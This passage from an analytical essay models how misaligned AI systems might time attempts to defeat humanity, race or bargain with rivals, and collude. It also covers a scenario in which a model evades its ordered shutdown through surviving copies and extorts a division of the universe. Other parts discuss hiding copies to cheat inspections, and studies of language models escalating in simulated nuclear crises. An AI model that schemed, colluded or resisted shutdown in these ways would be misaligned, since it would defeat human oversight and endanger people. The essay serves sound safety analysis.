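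In the right-hand column, the system would gain a lot if something held back its competitors. Suppose that after three years their number grew only 1.2-fold a year, and that bringing about this slowdown halved the system's chance of defeating humanity. If it then waited another ten years, it could reach a final chance of 2 per cent, twice what it gets by acting immediately. So a misaligned system might have reasons to support a slowdown in AI development, and its support would not show that it was safe.

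The model is very crude. It treats every other system as an enemy, and its competitors, unlike the developers in the preemption game, do not react to one another's plans.

### What a failed attempt would change

A second constructed example includes such reactions. Two systems know about each other, and each one's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year. If one acts and succeeds, the other gets nothing. If it fails, people respond, and the other is left with a chance *q* of succeeding later.

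Acting first with chance *p* is then worth *p*, and letting the other go first is worth (1 − *p*)*q*. These are equal when

*p* = *q*/(1 + *q*),

and one of the systems acts at that point.

| Chance left to the second system after a failure | First attempt | Chance that the first attempt succeeds | Chance that either system succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 5.6 | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | Year 5.1 | 33% | 67% |
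| 10% | Year 3.2 | 9% | 18% |
| None | At once | 1% | 1–2% |

A system without a rival would wait until year 6.6 and be sure of success. Rivalry makes the first attempt earlier and weaker, which could give people a warning. But in the first row the warning is useless because the second system carries on undisturbed and succeeds. People are safest when everyone expects them to shut down or lock away every dangerous system after the first failure. That expectation also provokes an immediate attempt, while the systems are still weak. Even a failed attempt could kill many people.

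If people did nothing after each failure, many weak attempts could be as dangerous as one strong one. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, 69 independent attempts would more likely than not include at least one success.

People would also have to recognise a failed attempt to take power, which might look like an unexplained fault on a server. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. Still, OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that a developer may respond to something far less serious than an attempt to take power.

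### How much a head start matters

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first powerful system could eliminate all later ones. In their model, the answer depends on three lengths of time: the lag before the second system appears, the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

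If both systems take the same time to become powerful, this condition does not depend on how long that time is. A slow rise to power therefore does not by itself prevent a single winner.

In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, so the first system is almost certain to win outright. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. If a second system followed six weeks after the first, the average interval between the record-setting models of 2025 and early 2026, and needed two weeks to defend itself, the first would have eight weeks to disable every rival, which is very little time unless it could do so entirely by hacking.

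Cyberattackers may have an early advantage over defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that when neither side has searched much for flaws in a computer system, the attacker will probably find one that the defender has missed. The advantage shrinks as the defender finds and repairs more flaws.

They think several powerful systems would probably be safer for people than one. If each new system had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human interests, a single winner would have a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, while a large population would include some aligned systems. But people could die as bystanders if the systems fought for long.

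Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that with more developers, the lags between them will be shorter and several systems will be more likely to survive. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who are nearly level have more reason to cut back on safety. If five independent systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41 per cent. If competition cuts each system's chance to 5 per cent, this falls to 23 per cent, which is still higher than the 10 per cent for a single system. However, the systems may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. One aligned system among five might also be unable to protect anyone.

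### An imagined partition

The AI Futures Project's scenario of competing superhuman AIs shows how such a contest might end in a bargain. Its three main AI systems are the two leading American models, Agent-4 and Elara-3, and the Chinese model Deep-2. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are misaligned, while Elara-3 turns out to be aligned.

Agent-4's developers discover that it is misaligned and the government orders them to shut it down, but copies survive elsewhere. By then, Agent-4 has formed an alliance with an earlier version of Deep-2. Each would do best by cooperating while that was useful and then betraying the other, so they combine in what AI Futures Project compares to a corporate merger. The alliance holds because neither is ever strong enough to seize power alone.

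By December 2027, the two allies have influence over weapons in several countries, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Waiting would leave them worse off, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon make Elara-3 much stronger than either of them. So they threaten war and offer a settlement.

Elara-3 and its human allies keep the Earth, and the three systems divide the rest of the universe:

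- Deep-2 gets 50 per cent.
- Agent-4 gets 25 per cent.
- Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

This is a very good deal for the weaker side. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 valued space in proportion to its size, a one-in-ten chance of all of it would be worth only a tenth, so any larger share would have been a gain. If Elara-3 had valued space the same way, it would have refused to settle for a quarter, unless war would have destroyed most of what there was to win. AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 is averse to risk and killing, and that the other two take advantage of this. On this account, a system that cares about people might have to give up more for peace than one that does not.

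The three systems then design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the settlement. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing power and send inspectors to the rest. The governments believe they have signed an arms-control treaty. Only a few senior American officials know that the AI systems have also divided up space.

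The analogy is closest for the governments that relied on Agent-4 or Deep-2. Like the Sultan of Witu, whose German protectors gave his country to Britain, they learn too late that their protectors have traded them away. China and other authoritarian states lose their governments to a world government led by the United States. The analogy is weaker for humanity as a whole, which loses three quarters of the universe but never held it, whereas Africans lost the land they lived on.

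The scenario illustrates a possibility without showing that it is likely. Its author thinks the settlement could just as easily have collapsed into war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found the sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs.

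### Bargains between AI systems

If AI systems can make deals with one another, competition gives them much less reason to hurry. In the simple model, three systems that pooled their efforts and kept newcomers out could wait until they were sure of defeating humanity, then each take a third. People would then get no early warning from failed attempts.

Colonial governments could divide land by treaty, but they could not merge into a single government. Two AI systems might in effect merge by building a successor that pursues both their goals, weighted by their strength. Suppose one system would win a war with 60 per cent probability and the other with 40, and that the war would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over. If the whole is worth 100 to each system, war is worth 48 to the first and 32 to the second. A successor that served their goals in the proportion 60 to 40 would be better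 for both, because nothing would be destroyed. Once it had replaced them, neither original system could break the agreement.

They would still have to trust each other while they built it, and a surprise attack could be tempting. Suppose each system gets 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each then does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do. But if a lone attacker got only 40, a system would do better to wait whenever it thought the other was more likely than not to wait too. Whether AI systems could cooperate may therefore depend on quite small differences in the value of a surprise attack.

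Inspection might help rival AI systems. Salisbury could not observe the German chancellor's intentions directly, but one AI system might examine another's parameters and run tests on a copy. Researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, and more capable systems might or might not do better. The inspected system could also hand over a copy that differs from the one running.

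An AI system could cheat on an agreement to disarm by storing a spare copy of itself beforehand. Italy could not hide a second army in case its treaty with Menelik failed. The AI system's partner would have to search the world's computers for hidden copies, much as the governments in the scenario search for undeclared chips. Copying also makes it harder to agree on shares, since a thousand copies with one goal could count as a thousand parties or as one.

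For Kokotajlo's argument from colonial history to work, a bargain among AI systems has to last only until people have lost control. It could break down later, as the peace among the European powers did in 1914, without the people it excluded getting anything back.

### Could people play AI systems off against one another?

Menelik got rifles and time because France preferred an independent Ethiopia to an Italian one. People might be in a similar position if each AI system preferred human control to a rival's victory. Whenever one system came close to winning, the others would have a reason to help people stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also compare people to small states, which can have influence in a coalition even when they are too weak to act alone.

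People would start with more bargaining power than Menelik had. They own the data centres and can decide which systems use them. They could also reward a system for reporting another's plans. The informer would gain trust and have one less competitor, so each conspirator would have reason to fear that another would inform first.

The plan has the same weakness as Gungunyane's diplomacy in southern Mozambique, which ended when Britain and Portugal agreed on a border. Once two AI systems agree on how to divide everything, neither needs people as a counterweight to the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison with small states is therefore too comforting, since a small state in a coalition usually also has courts, treaties or public opinion on its side.

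Menelik could also test a rifle by firing it, whereas people might have no good way to test an AI system's advice. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is right about Agent-4, but Agent-4 is more capable, and human experts cannot tell for certain which to believe. The exercise is still of some use, because the experts' best estimate persuades the president to shut Agent-4 down. More than a dozen other governments then take Agent-4 in because they fear American domination. This rivalry helps Agent-4, much as rivalries among African rulers helped the Europeans.

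Using one AI system against another is a poor substitute for building systems that people can trust. It is most promising while people can still check the answers themselves, for example by planting known faults and seeing which systems report them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can already watch AI models bargain and threaten in games. In 2022, Meta's system Cicero negotiated with people in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. More recent studies have language models play against one another.

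In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

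In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. When one side made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear attack, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

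GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. This looks like what the simple model predicts for a system about to lose its last chance. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

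The rules explain some of the aggression. In each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and very willing to take risks, and one scenario included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. Conceding would usually have been a poor strategy. Payne answers that the three models behaved quite differently under identical rules. That is true, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave under rules that rewarded compromise.

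In the games between copies of the same model, having the same training did not stop the copies from fighting when their instructions put them on opposite sides. The game between two copies of Claude turned nuclear by turn 4, and one copy had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, however, avoided nuclear war for all 40 turns.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which yielded 9,514 questions once different countries and wordings were filled in. Each of eight models answered every question five times, recommending a course of action from a fixed list, for about 380,000 answers in all.

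When asked how far to escalate a crisis, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. All five attempts at one of these questions gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time, even though nothing changed between attempts except the order of the options and the randomness in how the models choose words.

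Such inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the stable, long-term goals that the argument about rival AI systems requires. A government whose nuclear policy changed each time someone asked about it could hardly follow a plan for years. The models might be more consistent when pursuing a single task, but Jensen and colleagues did not set out to test that.

### Language models in the race game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same race that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people, in which players choose between Safe and Unsafe development. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds of a two-player race.

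| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano closely matched the human average but did not play like a typical person. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the players' sequences of moves, though about one sequence in eight fitted none. People used all eleven patterns, while just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. GPT-5-nano stuck to three cautious patterns 95 per cent of the time. If many companies relied on the same model, they might all be careful or all reckless, with little of the variety found among people.

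In Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation of players who imitate successful strategies, the best strategy depends on the maximum risk of a setback. When that maximum is 10 per cent, players do best by always choosing Unsafe. At 60 per cent, they do best by opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival, and at 90 per cent by opening with Safe and then copying the rival. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Pham and colleagues examined separately, did not change its play in this way. In one version of the story, it chose Safe every time at all three risk levels.

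Qwen may not have understood the game. It answered questions about the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. The other models may well do better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test.

A description of the company's boss could matter more than the state of the race. When leading a race with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time if the prompt didn't describe the boss, 6 per cent if it described a cautious boss and 63 per cent if it described one who liked risk. The model was more reckless in last place than in the lead with no description or a cautious boss, but more reckless in the lead with a risk-loving boss. Adding more competitors had no consistent effect across models.

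Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating these choices as a measure of a model's general safety or its real attitude to risk. A language model can play like a ruthless general because its instructions describe one, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting to be king. No model in the studies had anything to lose outside the game or was offered a way to gain power for itself.

Still, a model given real authority could do harm without having ambitions of its own. If a government put an AI system in command of drones and told it to win before a deadline, the drones would do the same damage whether the system wanted to win or was only playing a role. In these experiments, people wrote the goals, the deadlines and the rules for winning.
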